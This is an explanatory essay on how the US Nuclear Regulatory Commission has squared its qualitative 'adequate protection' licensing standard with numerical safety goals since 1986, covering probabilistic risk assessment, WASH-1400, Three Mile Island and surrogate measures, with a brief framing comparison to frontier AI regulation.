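# NRC safety goals and risk-informed regulation beside a qualitative licensing standard

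## The licensing standard and the arrival of risk calculations

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is the federal agency that licenses and inspects civilian nuclear reactors in the United States. By law it may license a reactor only if it finds that the plant will give the public "adequate protection", a phrase with no numerical definition. Since 1986 the agency has also had numerical goals for limiting how much a reactor adds to people's risk of death. These goals are guidance, not legal requirements, and for forty years the agency has been working out how to use them in decisions governed by a qualitative legal standard. People who design rules for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, face a similar problem.

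Up to five commissioners head the agency. In NRC usage they are "the Commission", and the agency's employees are "the staff".

### What the law requires

The standard comes from the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which authorized the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the NRC's predecessor, to write whatever regulations it needed to find that the use of nuclear material would "provide adequate protection to the health and safety of the public". The Act does not define adequate protection. The NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (Hossein Nourbakhsh, 2025) explains that Congress left the agency to give the term practical meaning using its technical expertise and all relevant information. Congress seems to have had little choice, since no commercial power reactor was yet running in the country. The NRC, which Congress created in 1974, works under the same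 authority. Its officials also use the phrase "no undue risk" to public health and safety, which they treat as equivalent to adequate protection.

The Commission has since declined chances to define adequate protection. In 1990 it told the staff that adequate protection is determined case by case for a particular plant and site, in light of the whole body of regulations, and that a generic definition was unnecessary. In 1997 it approved a working presumption, also recorded in the NRC history, that compliance with NRC requirements assures adequate protection. The presumption can fail if new information reveals an unforeseen hazard or shows that a known hazard is substantially more likely, and the NRC can then order measures beyond its own regulations. Most of the time, though, the presumption lets inspectors check whether a plant meets the rules instead of having to judge directly whether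 it is safe enough, which nobody can do. The harder question then becomes whether the rules are strict enough.

According to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC*, a summary of a 1987 appeals court decision, the relevant section of the Act does not mention economic costs, and the court concluded that the NRC may not consider them when it decides what adequate protection requires. The agency may consider costs only when it seeks more safety than adequate protection requires.

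The NRC also does not have to be certain that a plant is safe. White (2024), in *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation*, quotes an agency memo that describes the legal test as "reasonable assurance of adequate protection – not the elimination of all risk". "Adequate protection" concerns how safe the plant must be, and "reasonable assurance" concerns how confident the regulator must be that the plant meets that level. Neither term is defined numerically. The regulator's confidence can also grow as a project advances. In *Power Reactor Co. v. Electricians* (1961), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a provisional construction permit for which the AEC had found only reasonable assurance that a reactor of the general type proposed could run at the site without undue risk. The AEC could wait until the operating license to make the definitive finding of adequate protection.

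This wording has survived recent political pressure for a more exact standard. An executive order of May 2025 directed the NRC to replace qualitative safety tests with data-backed thresholds. In July 2026 the agency proposed a licensing overhaul that would define more closely which accidents a designer must plan for and would let applicants offer alternatives to many fixed limits. Formal safety findings would still rest on "reasonable assurance", according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (2026).

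### Safety without probabilities

For about two decades regulators applied the standard with no credible way to calculate how likely an accident was. At first they relied on distance. Bartel (2016), in *WASH-1400*, an NRC history, gives the rule that an AEC advisory committee under the physicist Edward Teller proposed in the late 1940s:

exclusion radius in miles = 0.01 × √(reactor power in kilowatts)

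A reactor of 250,000 kilowatts therefore needed five miles of empty land in every direction. The committee defended the rule by saying it knew too little to recommend letting people live any closer. The rule soon proved unworkable. At Hanford, the remote site in Washington State where the government made plutonium, the required circles of empty land extended past the edge of the reservation.

By 1956 the AEC had a fuller philosophy, which it described in a letter to Congress. Designers should recognize all the accidents that could release unsafe amounts of radioactivity and reduce their probability to "an acceptable minimum", although nobody could compute that probability at the time. They should also use containment and isolation to protect the public if an accident happened anyway.

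Engineers worked instead with deterministic requirements, which oblige the designer to assume that a specified accident happens, such as a major rupture in the cooling system or the stoppage of a main pump, and to show under pessimistic assumptions that the plant can cope. *White Paper on Risk-Informed and Performance-Based Regulation*, a policy statement that Vietti-Cook (1999) issued as the Commission's secretary, breaks risk into the accidents that could happen, the likelihood of each, and the harm that each would do. Deterministic analysis addresses the accidents and the harm explicitly, but likelihood enters only beforehand, when someone decides which accidents are "credible" enough to analyze. In Bartel's example, a loss of power from the grid was credible and a meteor strike was not.

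Engineers used safety margins and defense in depth to compensate for what they did not know. Safety margins allowed for errors in their calculations by making a component stronger, or a cooling system larger, than the analysis required. Defense in depth guarded against accidents they had failed to imagine. It means using successive layers of protection, so that safety never depends wholly on any single element of a plant's design, construction, maintenance or operation. If normal cooling fails, there is emergency cooling; if that fails, there is a containment building; and if the building leaks, there are emergency plans and, ideally, few people living nearby.

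Over the years the AEC and then the NRC wrote these practices into regulations. White describes this as a shift from "licensing by order", in which the staff judged each application largely on its own, to "licensing by rule", in which applicants show that they meet codified requirements. The rules specified what adequate protection required. Regulators had no figure for how much risk remained at a plant that met every rule, and they did not address the question directly.

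### How a probabilistic risk assessment works

A probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) calculates what can go wrong at a plant, how often, and with what consequences. Its basic tool is the event tree, which starts from a disturbance and branches at each point where a safety system could work or fail.

Suiting a simple example with invented round numbers, a plant loses its normal cooling once in ten years, a frequency of 0.1 per reactor-year. The chain reaction stops, but radioactive decay keeps heating the fuel, so the plant still needs cooling. It has two emergency pumps, A and B. Either can provide enough cooling alone, and each fails one time in a hundred when needed.

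| Pump A | Pump B | Frequency per reactor-year | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| works | not needed | 0.1 × 0.99 = 0.099 | core stays cool |
| fails | works | 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.00099 | core stays cool |
| fails | fails | 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00001 | core damage |

Only the path in the bottom row damages the core, and it occurs once in 100,000 reactor-years. A real PRA has thousands of such paths from many starting events. The plant's core damage frequency (CDF) is the sum of the frequencies of all the paths that end in severely damaged fuel.

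Analysts estimate the one-in-a-hundred figure with a fault tree, because whole safety systems fail too rarely for anyone to count the failures. The tree starts from the failed system and works backward to the stuck valves, operator errors and maintenance mistakes that could have caused it. Data may exist for these smaller failures.

The multiplication in the bottom row also assumes that the two pumps fail independently. Bartel gives the standard counterexample of two pumps that both fail because they received the same incorrect maintenance. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Suppose that when pump A has failed, the chance that B fails too is one in ten instead of one in a hundred. Core damage then has a frequency of 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.0001, ten times higher, although neither pump is less reliable on its own. In an early attempt at the calculation in the mid-1960s, a contractor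 told the AEC that the probability of a catastrophic accident lay between one in 100 million and one in ten quadrillion per year. At the low end, a reactor would run on average for some 700,000 times the age of the universe before a disaster. AEC officials did not believe the estimate, and they attributed much of the error to common-cause failures.

Analysts divide a PRA into three levels. Level 1 estimates the frequency of core damage. Level 2 estimates how much radioactive material would escape from the containment building, and how often. Level 3 uses the weather, the evacuation and the local population to estimate the resulting doses, illnesses and deaths. In the example with independent pumps, if containment failed in one core-damage accident out of ten, a release would occur once in a million reactor-years. If a person living nearby then had one chance in a hundred of dying from the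 release, the reactor would add one chance in 100 million per year to that person's risk of death. Each level includes the errors of the level before it and adds some of its own.

### The Reactor Safety Study and the Lewis review

The first full-scale PRA grew out of a senator's request. In 1957 the AEC had published a study of the worst accident its experts could postulate. The study described alarming consequences but gave no realistic probability for them, and some of the specialists consulted refused to offer a number. A 1965 update projected worse consequences because reactors had grown, and the AEC kept it unpublished. When Senator Mike Gravel asked to see it in 1970, the agency refused and promised a new study instead. Stephen Hanauer, the AEC adviser who recruited the nuclear engineer Norman Rasmussen to lead the new study, wondered, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really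 know how?", according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*.

The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), usually called WASH-1400 after its report number, took some 60 people three years and put the probability of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. For the 100 reactors expected in the country by about 1980, that meant one chance in 200 each year of a melt at one of them. Most melts would kill nobody outside the plant in the short term. To estimate deaths from radioactive releases, Rasmussen's team computed about 140,000 combinations of release size, weather and exposed population. They estimated that an accident at one of the 100 plants would kill 1,000 or more people once in a million years, and noted in the executive summary that a meteor was equally likely to kill that many in an American population center. The team did not judge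 whether such a risk was acceptable, and left that to "a broader segment of society".

Critics thought the arithmetic did not justify the confidence of the comparisons, and in 1977, after a complaint from Representative Morris Udall, the NRC appointed seven outside experts to review the study. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) concluded that event trees and fault trees were sound and, with adequate data, the best tool available for assessing risk, and that the NRC should use them more. But they would not vouch for the study's numbers. Rasmussen's team had stated its accident probabilities to within a factor of five either way. The reviewers found those error bounds "greatly understated" because of thin data, weak statistics and an inability to quantify common-cause failures, but could not say by how much.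 They also could not tell whether the core-melt figure was too high or too low, and added that no analyst can ever prove that an event tree is complete. They thought the executive summary described the study poorly and had lent itself to misuse.

One reviewer, the physicist Frank von Hippel, went further and doubted that the method could ever give high confidence in a melt probability well below the limit set by experience. Operating experience at the time of WASH-1400 was about 200 reactor-years without a melt. Even if melts came once every 200 reactor-years on average, a hundred times the study's rate, the chance of seeing none in that time would have been better than one in three, so operating history could not come close to confirming the study's figure.

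The Commission accepted the review. Hendrie (1979), the NRC's chairman, sent Congress a policy statement in January 1979 in which the commissioners withdrew any endorsement of the executive summary and said they did not consider the study's estimate of overall risk reliable. They still supported wider use of PRA. The staff could use the study's probabilities to compare designs or requirements, but not as the principal basis for any regulatory decision. That division makes sense because a comparison can remain valid when the same error affects both sides, even though that error would make an absolute figure wrong.

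### Three Mile Island and the demand for a goal

Ten weeks later, on March 28, 1979, the second reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partially melted. The pumps that moved water through the secondary cooling system failed, and an unauthorized maintenance procedure kept the auxiliary pumps from delivering any water. A relief valve opened correctly but then stuck open, and cooling water drained out of the reactor while the control panel indicated that the valve had closed. The public received no significant dose of radiation.

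The accident at Three Mile Island was a small loss-of-coolant accident that human error made worse. WASH-1400 had ranked both small leaks and human error among the important contributors to risk, and Lewis and colleagues had complained six months before the accident that the NRC's research and regulatory priorities did not adequately reflect this finding. If anything, a partial melt so early in the industry's life cast some doubt on the study's figure of one in 20,000. But the accident supported its findings about where the danger lay, which the deterministic list had obscured by emphasizing the largest pipe breaks.

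The Three Mile Island accident also exposed a gap in the standard. The plant had an operating license, so the government had already found reasonable assurance of adequate protection there, yet no official document explained how much remaining risk the government had accepted in making that finding. A presidential commission under John Kemeny and the NRC's own special inquiry under Mitchell Rogovin both recommended that the agency better explain its objectives and its philosophy of how safe is safe enough. The NRC replied that it was ready to prepare an explicit policy statement. Its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a standing panel of outside experts, had already gone further by urging the agency in a May 1979 letter to consider quantitative safety goals. Committee members conceded that engineering judgment would often remain the main or only basis for a decision, but they wanted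 numbers as "yardsticks" for that judgment. Their trial goals of 1980 became the starting point for the policy that the Commission adopted in 1986.

### Risk-informed and risk-based decisions

As PRA improved, the Commission had to decide how much authority to give its results. In 1995 it called for using PRA more in all regulatory matters, as far as methods and data allowed, to complement deterministic requirements and defense in depth. In March 1999, Vietti-Cook issued a white paper, filed as SECY-98-144, that defined two terms officials still use.

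The Commission does not endorse risk-based decisions, which rest solely on the numerical results of a risk assessment. Like the Lewis reviewers two decades earlier, it considers PRA results too uncertain, mainly because nobody can be sure that the analysis is complete. Its one exception is that a licensee may use a probabilistic calculation to show compliance with a particular criterion, such as a dose limit.

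In a risk-informed decision, officials consider the results of the risk assessment together with other factors, including engineering judgment, operating experience and defense in depth. A PRA may show that a deterministic rule is needlessly strict, or it may reveal a danger that the rules don't cover. The Commission placed the risk-informed approach between the purely deterministic and the risk-based, and let where a decision should fall on that range depend on the details of each issue. It didn't assign weights to the factors, so two officials can both make risk-informed decisions using the same calculation and reach opposite conclusions about the same plant.

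## The 1986 safety goals and their two health objectives

Most of the numbers that officials weigh in risk-informed decisions trace back to a policy statement on safety goals that the Commission issued in August 1986. The statement sets two qualitative goals and two numerical tests of them, called quantitative health objectives (QHOs). It was the Commission's answer to the question of how safe is safe enough, which the Three Mile Island inquiries had raised, and it did not change the legal standard.

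### The goals and their tests

The first goal is that individuals should bear "no significant additional risk to life and health" from the operation of nuclear plants. The Commission wanted people who live or work near a plant to be able to go about their lives without special concern about it. The second goal is that nuclear power's risks to life and health across society should be "comparable to or less than" those of generating electricity by "viable competing technologies", and should not add significantly to society's other risks.

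The two QHOs compare a plant's contribution with risks that people already face:

- For an average individual near the plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be at most 0.1% of the total risk of prompt death from the other accidents to which Americans are generally exposed.
- For the population in the area, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant's operation should be at most 0.1% of the total risk of fatal cancer from all other causes.

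Neither quantitative health objective compares nuclear power with coal or gas, so the part of the second goal about competing technologies has no numerical test of its own.

The term "average individual" has a technical meaning, which Travers (2001), as head of the NRC staff, kept in a proposed revision, *Modified Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement*. The person is average in age, other biological risk factors, and location. Analysts average the estimated risks of everyone who lives within one mile of the site boundary. If nobody lives that close, they assume one person living a mile away. Suppose 200 residents live downwind and each faces a risk of 10 in 10 million per year, while 800 others each face 1 in 10 million. The average is 2.8 in 10 million, which is below the limit of what works out at 5 in 10 million, although the 200 residents downwind each face twice that limit.

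The Commission chose one mile because its accident calculations showed the greatest risk of prompt death from radiation within that distance. For cancer it used a radius of 10 miles, within which it expected most of the significant exposures. The cancer objective covers routine emissions as well as accidents, but the Commission considered those emissions too small to need plant-by-plant analysis.

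The Commission also specified that analysts should compare mean estimates with the objectives. This matters because the uncertainty in a PRA often spans factors of ten. If an analyst thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 1, 10 or 100 in 100 million, the middle value is 10 but the mean is 37, because the highest value dominates the average. The mean therefore reflects some of the uncertainty, but only what the analyst has thought to include. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards complained in March 1986 that it saw no adequate guidance on how to use such uncertain results in a decision. The Commission answered that officials should identify the assumptions that drive the uncertainty and support the probabilities with deterministic arguments.

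### Deriving the numbers

The policy statement expresses the QHOs as percentages of the accident and cancer death rates, so multiplying each percentage by the corresponding rate gives an annual risk. In the early 1980s, about 5 in every 10,000 Americans died in accidents each year, and about 2 in every 1,000 died of cancer.

prompt death: 5 in 10,000 × 0.001 = 5 in 10 million per year

fatal cancer: 2 in 1,000 × 0.001 = 2 in 1 million per year

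The two figures depend on background rates, so more fatal car crashes would slightly raise the permitted risk from reactors. In practice, people treat the figures as fixed. The 2019 industry guidance for advanced reactors, which the NRC endorsed with clarifications in 2020, uses them.

In a district of 10,000 people, cancer would ordinarily kill about 20 a year. A plant exactly at the cancer objective would add 0.02 deaths a year, or one every 50 years. Chance alone would move the annual total up or down by four or five. The Commission relied on a similar comparison when it said the added cancer risk would be a small fraction of the normal year-to-year variation.

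The Commission presented the 0.1% ratio as a judgment. It said the ratio was low enough "to support an expectation" that a plant's neighbors would have no special concern, but that a risk above 0.1% would not necessarily be a significant additional risk. A plant that misses the QHOs may therefore still satisfy the safety goals, although meeting them is good evidence that it does. The Commission allowed this leeway because it considered the calculations too uncertain for anything firmer than "aiming points or numerical benchmarks". It also insisted that it was discussing "acceptable risks, not acceptable deaths", and that it would never regard a death from a nuclear plant as routine or permissible.

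The prompt-death objective is usually the harder one to meet. If the risk to a plant's closest neighbors is within that limit, the estimated cancer risk out to 10 miles will generally be well below the cancer objective.

### The drafts from 1980 to 1986

The advisory committee's trial proposal of October 1980 was more elaborate than anything the Commission adopted. For each kind of risk, it set an upper limit, above which the risk was unacceptable, and a lower goal. These applied to dangerous conditions inside the reactor, the risk to the most exposed individual, and total deaths in society. For delayed cancer deaths, the committee compared nuclear power with coal. It cited estimates that pollution from a coal plant killed between 10 and 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours, a little more than a large reactor generates in a year. It set the nuclear limit at 10 deaths for the same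 output and the goal at fewer than two.

The committee also proposed giving extra weight to catastrophes by raising the number of early deaths in an accident to the power of 1.2. One accident with 1,000 early deaths would count as about 4,000 deaths, while 1,000 accidents with one early death each would count as 1,000. The owner of a plant that met the goals would still have to reduce risk to a level "as low as reasonably achievable", spending up to $1 million for each delayed cancer death averted and $5 million for each early death averted, with early deaths counted after the weighting.

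Others proposed looser figures for individuals. In 1981 the Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade association, suggested that the most exposed person's added risk of death should stay below one in 100,000 per year. Chauncey Starr of the Electric Power Research Institute suggested an upper bound of about one in 10,000, similar to the risks of everyday life, and a far lower target for designers. The Commission's eventual prompt-death objective is 20 times stricter than the trade association's figure, but it applies to an average neighbor rather than the most exposed person and covers only prompt deaths.

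The Commission published a draft in 1982 and, in 1983, a revised policy for a two-year trial. Both included the 0.1% ratios, but the other provisions changed between drafts, and several were dropped.

| | Advisory committee, 1980 | Draft, 1982 | Trial policy, 1983 | Final policy, 1986 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | upper limit and goal | goal only | goal only | goal only |
| Radius for cancer risk | none; most exposed person | 50 miles | 50 miles | 10 miles |
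| "As low as reasonably achievable" | yes | yes | no | no |
| Value of averted harm | $1 million or $5 million per death | $1,000 per person-rem | $1,000 per person-rem | none |
| Core melts per reactor-year | goal of 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | none |

A person-rem is a unit of collective radiation dose, equal to one rem received by one person or the same total spread over several people. Under the 1982 draft, the $1,000 figure applied to improvements at plants that already met the numerical guidelines, so the search for cheap ways to reduce risk would continue even after a plant met them. In 1983 the Commission confined the figure mainly to plants that missed an objective and ruled out further cost-benefit analysis once a plant met them all, so the regulator could stop asking for improvements at that point. The 1986 policy statement omitted the dollar figure, though the NRC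 continued to use one in its cost-benefit analyses.

During the two-year trial, the Commission barred the staff from using the goals in licensing. The staff instead compared the goals with a few generic decisions already made and found the decisions generally consistent with them. But the result depended on how the staff applied the goals, how it viewed the uncertainties and which outside factors it considered, so the trial could hardly have shown that the goals were wrong.

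With the advisory committee's support, the staff's senior review group obtained one substantive change, which was to average the cancer risk over 10 miles instead of 50. The smaller circle makes the test stricter because it leaves out many distant people whose low risk would bring down the average. The staff also suggested that the statement not present the QHOs as separate objectives, but the committee objected and the Commission kept them.

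The final text turned the core-melt objective into a general intention. The Commission would pursue "reasonable assurance", with due regard for uncertainty, that a severe core-damage accident would not happen at a US plant. It also proposed for staff study that large releases of radioactive material should occur less than once in a million reactor-years.

Commissioners James Asselstine and Frederick Bernthal concurred but added their own views, according to the NRC history. Both thought the statement left too much out. Asselstine wanted a containment standard under which fewer than one in 100 severe core-damage accidents would lead to containment failure. He also argued that the next generation of reactors should have to be substantially safer than existing ones. Bernthal wanted the Commission to commit to no more than one severe core-damage accident in the country per century on average,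 and no more than one accident with substantial damage outside the plant per thousand years. For a fleet of about 100 reactors, his figures come to one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 per reactor-year. The NRC later adopted the same two figures as working benchmarks for core damage and for large early releases.

Their objection has merit because health objectives alone don't specify how much to rely on preventing accidents and how much on containing them. An operator could in principle meet both QHOs with a reactor whose core melts fairly often inside a very good containment, or with one whose core almost never melts but whose containment is poor. Defense in depth requires both good prevention and good containment.

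### Goals for the rules, not for the license

The Commission wrote in 1986 that the goals did not replace its regulations and were not to be the "sole basis for licensing decisions", though information developed under them could be one factor. In 1987 the advisory committee proposed that the staff use the goals to judge whether the regulations were adequate, and calculate the risks of particular plants only as a sample to inform that judgment. The Commission supported this proposal.

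The Commission gave fuller instructions in June 1990, in a memorandum from its secretary, *SECY-89-102* (Chilk, 1990). It told the staff to use the goals generically, not for specific licensing decisions, and to aim for a risk level consistent with them when writing or revising rules. The Commission set this limit partly because it considered the results of risk assessments still too uncertain to serve as licensing standards, even though the sample of plants whose assessments the NRC had reviewed appeared to do better than the QHOs. Because some important matters, such as how well people run a plant, were also hard to calculate, the Commission told the staff not to hold back proposals whose benefits nobody could quantify.

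The Commission also had a legal reason to keep the safety goals separate from adequate protection. The NRC may not consider cost when it orders backfits (new requirements for plants that already have a license) that are needed for adequate protection. For other backfits, its Backfit Rule generally requires a substantial increase in safety that justifies the cost. The agency had defended this distinction in court, and the Commission said that it "must not depart from or be seen as obscuring" those arguments. If the safety goals had defined adequate protection, the NRC would have had to order every change needed to meet them, regardless of cost.

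Chilk described the goals as guidance on "how far to go" when proposing safety improvements. An improvement that passed the tests of the Backfit Rule could go ahead unless it was inadvisable under the goals. The goals therefore limit the regulator as well as the industry, because the staff has a weak case for demanding more once plants are safe enough by the Commission's own definition.

The advisory committee saw a closer connection between the goals and the law. It accepted the presumption that compliance with the regulations assures adequate protection, but in two 1989 letters it argued that this presumption is justified only if the plants built and run under the regulations meet the safety goals as a class. The goals would then play an "important, but indirect, role in defining adequate protection". The committee understood the staff to regard the goals as something to aim for but not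 necessarily reach.

If new calculations showed the whole fleet exceeding a QHO, the regulations would be inadequate in the committee's view, and compliance with them would no longer show that the public was adequately protected. In the Commission's view, the plants could still provide adequate protection, and each improvement would have to pass the cost test. The Commission had little reason to resolve the disagreement in 1990, because the plants it had sampled seemed to meet the objectives by a wide margin.

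In 1998 the committee returned to its idea of paired numbers, an upper limit and a goal. The NRC would act immediately if risk was above the limit, weigh costs and benefits if it was between the two, and do nothing if it was below the goal. Travers (2000), in *Modifications to the Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement*, replied that the Backfit Rule already created three such regions, with adequate protection as the upper boundary. The rule does have that structure, but its upper boundary has no number. Travers argued that a risk estimate does not capture everything considered in a finding of adequate protection, such as the quality of construction, maintenance and management. The NRC (1999) had conceded in an earlier staff paper that a three-tier scheme could benefit from a definition of adequate protection. The Commission postponed any attempt to define it quantitatively until the agency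 had more experience with risk-informed regulation.

### What the goals leave out

The Commission excluded sabotage and the theft of nuclear material because it had no basis for measuring those risks. Analysts can estimate how often equipment fails from past records, but an attacker chooses the time and looks for the weakest point, so an invented frequency might have made the whole calculation look more precise than it was. However, leaving sabotage out treats its risk as zero in any comparison with the quantitative health objectives. It is also odd that the Commission said it would keep these risks at their "present very low level", since it had just said it could not measure them.

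It also set no limit on total harm. The second QHO refers to "the population", but the advisory committee pointed out in 1985 that it is really a goal for individual risk, because the number of people affected makes no difference to it. Two plants that each add a cancer risk of 2 in a million per year would both pass, even if 10,000 people live within 10 miles of the first and a million live within 10 miles of the second. The expected deaths would be 0.02 a year near the first and 2 a year near the second. The calculation also leaves out people beyond 10 miles, although a large release could give small doses to a great many of them.

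Travers defended the QHO by arguing that the Commission had framed its goals as fractions of existing risk, and that a fraction is best measured where the plant adds the most risk. The staff does count larger populations when it analyzes the costs and benefits of a proposed rule, adding up radiation doses out to 50 miles. But that analysis is used to decide whether a single improvement is worth its cost, and doesn't cap the harm a plant may threaten, as the committee's 1980 limits on societal deaths would have done.

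Of the goals' omissions, the NRC has debated land contamination most. In 1980 the advisory committee raised the possible loss of farmland or an important aquifer, but could find no sound basis for a limit. In 1985 the staff's review group recommended counting only the economic value of such losses, because the rest was hard to quantify. Four months before the final policy statement, the Chernobyl disaster in Soviet Ukraine forced the evacuation of a large area. The NRC (1998) later acknowledged in a staff paper that the accident had shown that contamination could have a major effect on society.

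This gap is serious because measures that save lives can leave the loss of land unchanged or even increase it. If everyone leaves in time, an accident may cause no prompt deaths and few cancers but still make a region uninhabitable. In the calculations Travers described, much of the population's dose after a large release comes from contaminated ground and food, so the total depends heavily on when the authorities move people out. The standard assumption was that people would be relocated wherever the projected dose exceeded 2 rem in the first year or 0.5 rem in any later year. A stricter threshold lowers the computed dose but increases the abandoned area, and a test based only on deaths counts the benefit of relocation without counting the lost land.

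Even so, Travers recommended against a numerical goal for land contamination. Most plant risk assessments had never calculated contamination, and the available tools were weak at long distances. These were good reasons not to trust a number in 2000, but weaker reasons to have no goal, since the Commission had adopted the QHOs despite large uncertainties about deaths.

### Two failed revisions

Travers's 2000 paper also proposed other changes, most of them to align the policy statement with existing NRC practice. He wanted to add the core-damage and early-release benchmarks, make preventing severe core damage a third qualitative goal, and state that there should be "no adverse impact on the environment". Participants at a public workshop in November 1999 had shown little enthusiasm for any revision. A representative of the advocacy group Public Citizen feared that the NRC would use new goals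 to relax its rules, and also doubted the validity of existing PRAs. Industry representatives said that the 1986 statement worked well and that turning the benchmarks into fundamental goals would create a much stricter policy.

The Commission accepted most of the package in June 2000 but rejected the core-damage goal and the environmental sentence (Vietti-Cook, 2000, *Staff Requirements*). In place of that sentence, it preferred to say that the NRC would consider the need to minimize environmental harm. It also asked for a statement that the safety goals are goals and not limits. The staff rewrote the text accordingly, and the advisory committee had no objection (Larkins, 2000, *Proposed Revision to the Commission's Safety Goal Policy Statement for Reactors*).

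The commissioners then voted the new version down four to one in April 2001, with only Greta Dicus in favor (NRC, *Commission Voting Record*, 2001). In *Staff Requirements*, Vietti-Cook (2001) explained that the commissioners wanted the staff to return with "a more significant revision" once the agency's risk-informed programs had progressed further. No such revision followed, and the policy statement still reads as it did in 1986.

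The 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan reopened the question of economic harm. In August 2012, the staff offered the Commission a choice in SECY-12-0110 between making no changes, updating the guidance for cost-benefit analysis, and exploring larger changes, including a policy statement, modeled on the safety goals, on property damage outside the plant. The advisory committee favored exploring the larger changes, though three members preferred the update because it would correct inconsistencies and keep regulation stable. The staff also recommended the update, and the Commission approved it in March 2013. According to the NRC history, the commissioners added that economic consequences should not be "equivalent in regulatory character" to adequate protection. The staff can therefore count lost homes and farmland as costs when it decides whether a safety improvement is worthwhile, but the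 NRC has no goal for how much land a reactor accident may put at risk.

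## Core damage and large release as stand-ins for deaths

To compare a single plant with the QHOs, an analyst needs a Level 3 PRA, whose result depends on the weather, where people live and how quickly they evacuate. A plant's engineers control none of these, and a new housing estate nearby could change the result even if the reactor stayed the same. In a 1996 letter, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards called it "impractical" to rely only on the QHOs for routine decisions about individual plants (attached to Callan's 1998 staff paper to the Commission, *Modifications to the Safety Goal Policy Statement*). In practice, the NRC uses surrogates, which are measures that stand in for deaths and are easier to calculate.

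### Four levels of objectives

According to the NRC history, the advisory committee proposed a hierarchy in May 1987. The two qualitative goals formed the top level, and the QHOs formed the second. The third level was the guideline the Commission had offered for study in 1986, that large releases should occur less than once in a million reactor-years.

The fourth level set objectives for the plant itself. The core should melt less than once in 10,000 reactor-years at all but a few existing plants, and a melt should have less than one chance in ten of leading to a large release. These two objectives mainly reflected the design of the plant's systems, so the committee also wanted one for how well people run the plant. It called this essential but had no measure to propose. In 1990 the Commission agreed that operation was vital to safety and told the staff to treat it as a major source of uncertainty.

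The levels are not quite consistent. A melt frequency of 1 in 10,000 reactor-years and a one-in-ten chance of containment failure give a large release once in 100,000 reactor-years, ten times the third-level figure of one in a million. Meeting that figure would require a containment that fails only once in a hundred melts, the standard Commissioner Asselstine had wanted in 1986. The committee said that comparing the other two numbers was not enough to set the containment objective, because an accident can be stopped at several stages between a core melt and a threat to the containment.

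The committee also wrote tests for any objective placed below another in the hierarchy, and in 1991 the Commission told the staff to keep them in mind. A lower-level objective should:

- be consistent with the level above;
- not be so conservative that it creates a new policy in practice;
- be simpler than the level above;
- provide a basis for ensuring that plants meet the safety goals;
- apply broadly to different plants;
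- make sense to the public;
- fit the way analysts already use PRA.

The second and fourth tests are in tension. A surrogate has to be strict enough that a plant meeting it almost certainly meets the QHOs, and the easy way to ensure that is to make it very strict. But if the staff enforced a surrogate 100 times stricter than the QHOs, they would have changed the agency's answer to "how safe is safe enough" without a vote of the commissioners.

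### The search for a large release

The 1986 guideline gave a frequency for large releases but did not define "large release". In 1989 the staff suggested "a release that has a potential for causing an offsite early fatality". It saw no need for a surrogate for cancer, since the prompt-death objective was harder to meet. The Commission wanted a definition that described the release without reference to site features. It knew that the guideline was stricter than the QHOs but believed the difference was within a factor of ten. The staff then proposed to define a large release as an amount of radioactivity that could cause one or more prompt deaths at a representative site. The Commission approved the proposal, and the staff then had to determine that amount.

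Brookhaven National Laboratory did part of that work. Hanson, Davis and Mubayi (1994), in *Calculations in Support of a Potential Definition of Large Release*, modeled a generic site with a cautious assumption about population density. They considered several emergency responses, including no evacuation, an average evacuation, a more pessimistic evacuation, and sheltering indoors. For each response, they started with simplified versions of releases from earlier risk studies, then adjusted the timing, the amount of radioactive material in the core and the fraction of each element that escaped until their model predicted an average of one early death. Many different releases met that condition, and the choice among them depended on which characteristics were considered important.

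The staff also found that the guideline was far stricter than the Commission had thought. In SECY-93-138, a paper of May 1993, it concluded that any definition of a large release, combined with a frequency of one in a million, would be several orders of magnitude more conservative than the QHOs. An invented example shows how the gap arises. Suppose that 1,000 people live within a mile of a plant and that a release just big enough to count kills one of them on average. If such a release happens once in a million years, the average neighbor's risk is:

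1 in 1,000,000 × 1 in 1,000 = 1 in 1 billion per year

The prompt-death objective allows 5 in 10 million, which is 500 times more. The Commission's factor of ten is correct only if a large release gives the average neighbor at least a 1 in 20 chance of dying promptly.

The guideline therefore failed the committee's second test, and the staff asked to stop work on a definition. The committee agreed, arguing that a definition of a large release would either replace the safety goals or, if it matched the QHOs, be redundant. The redundancy objection is weak, because every good surrogate is redundant in this sense and is useful because it is easier to calculate. The committee's better reason was that objectives for core damage and containment already served the same purpose. The Commission ended work on the definition in June 1993.

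The search for a definition of a large release ended without one, but the one-in-a-million figure remains in the 1986 policy statement because the commissioners rejected the revision that would have removed it. The figure also stayed in use for new reactor designs. Because there was no definition, General Electric set the threshold for its advanced boiling-water reactor at a radiation dose well below anything that would count as large. In 2012 the Commission decided that new plants should switch to large early release frequency (LERF) by the time they first load fuel.

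### Early release and the arithmetic behind the surrogates

After 1993 the staff had two working measures for existing plants. One was a core damage frequency (CDF) of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, which the Commission had called "a very useful subsidiary benchmark" in 1990. The other was a conditional containment failure probability of 0.1, which is the chance that the containment fails once the core is damaged.

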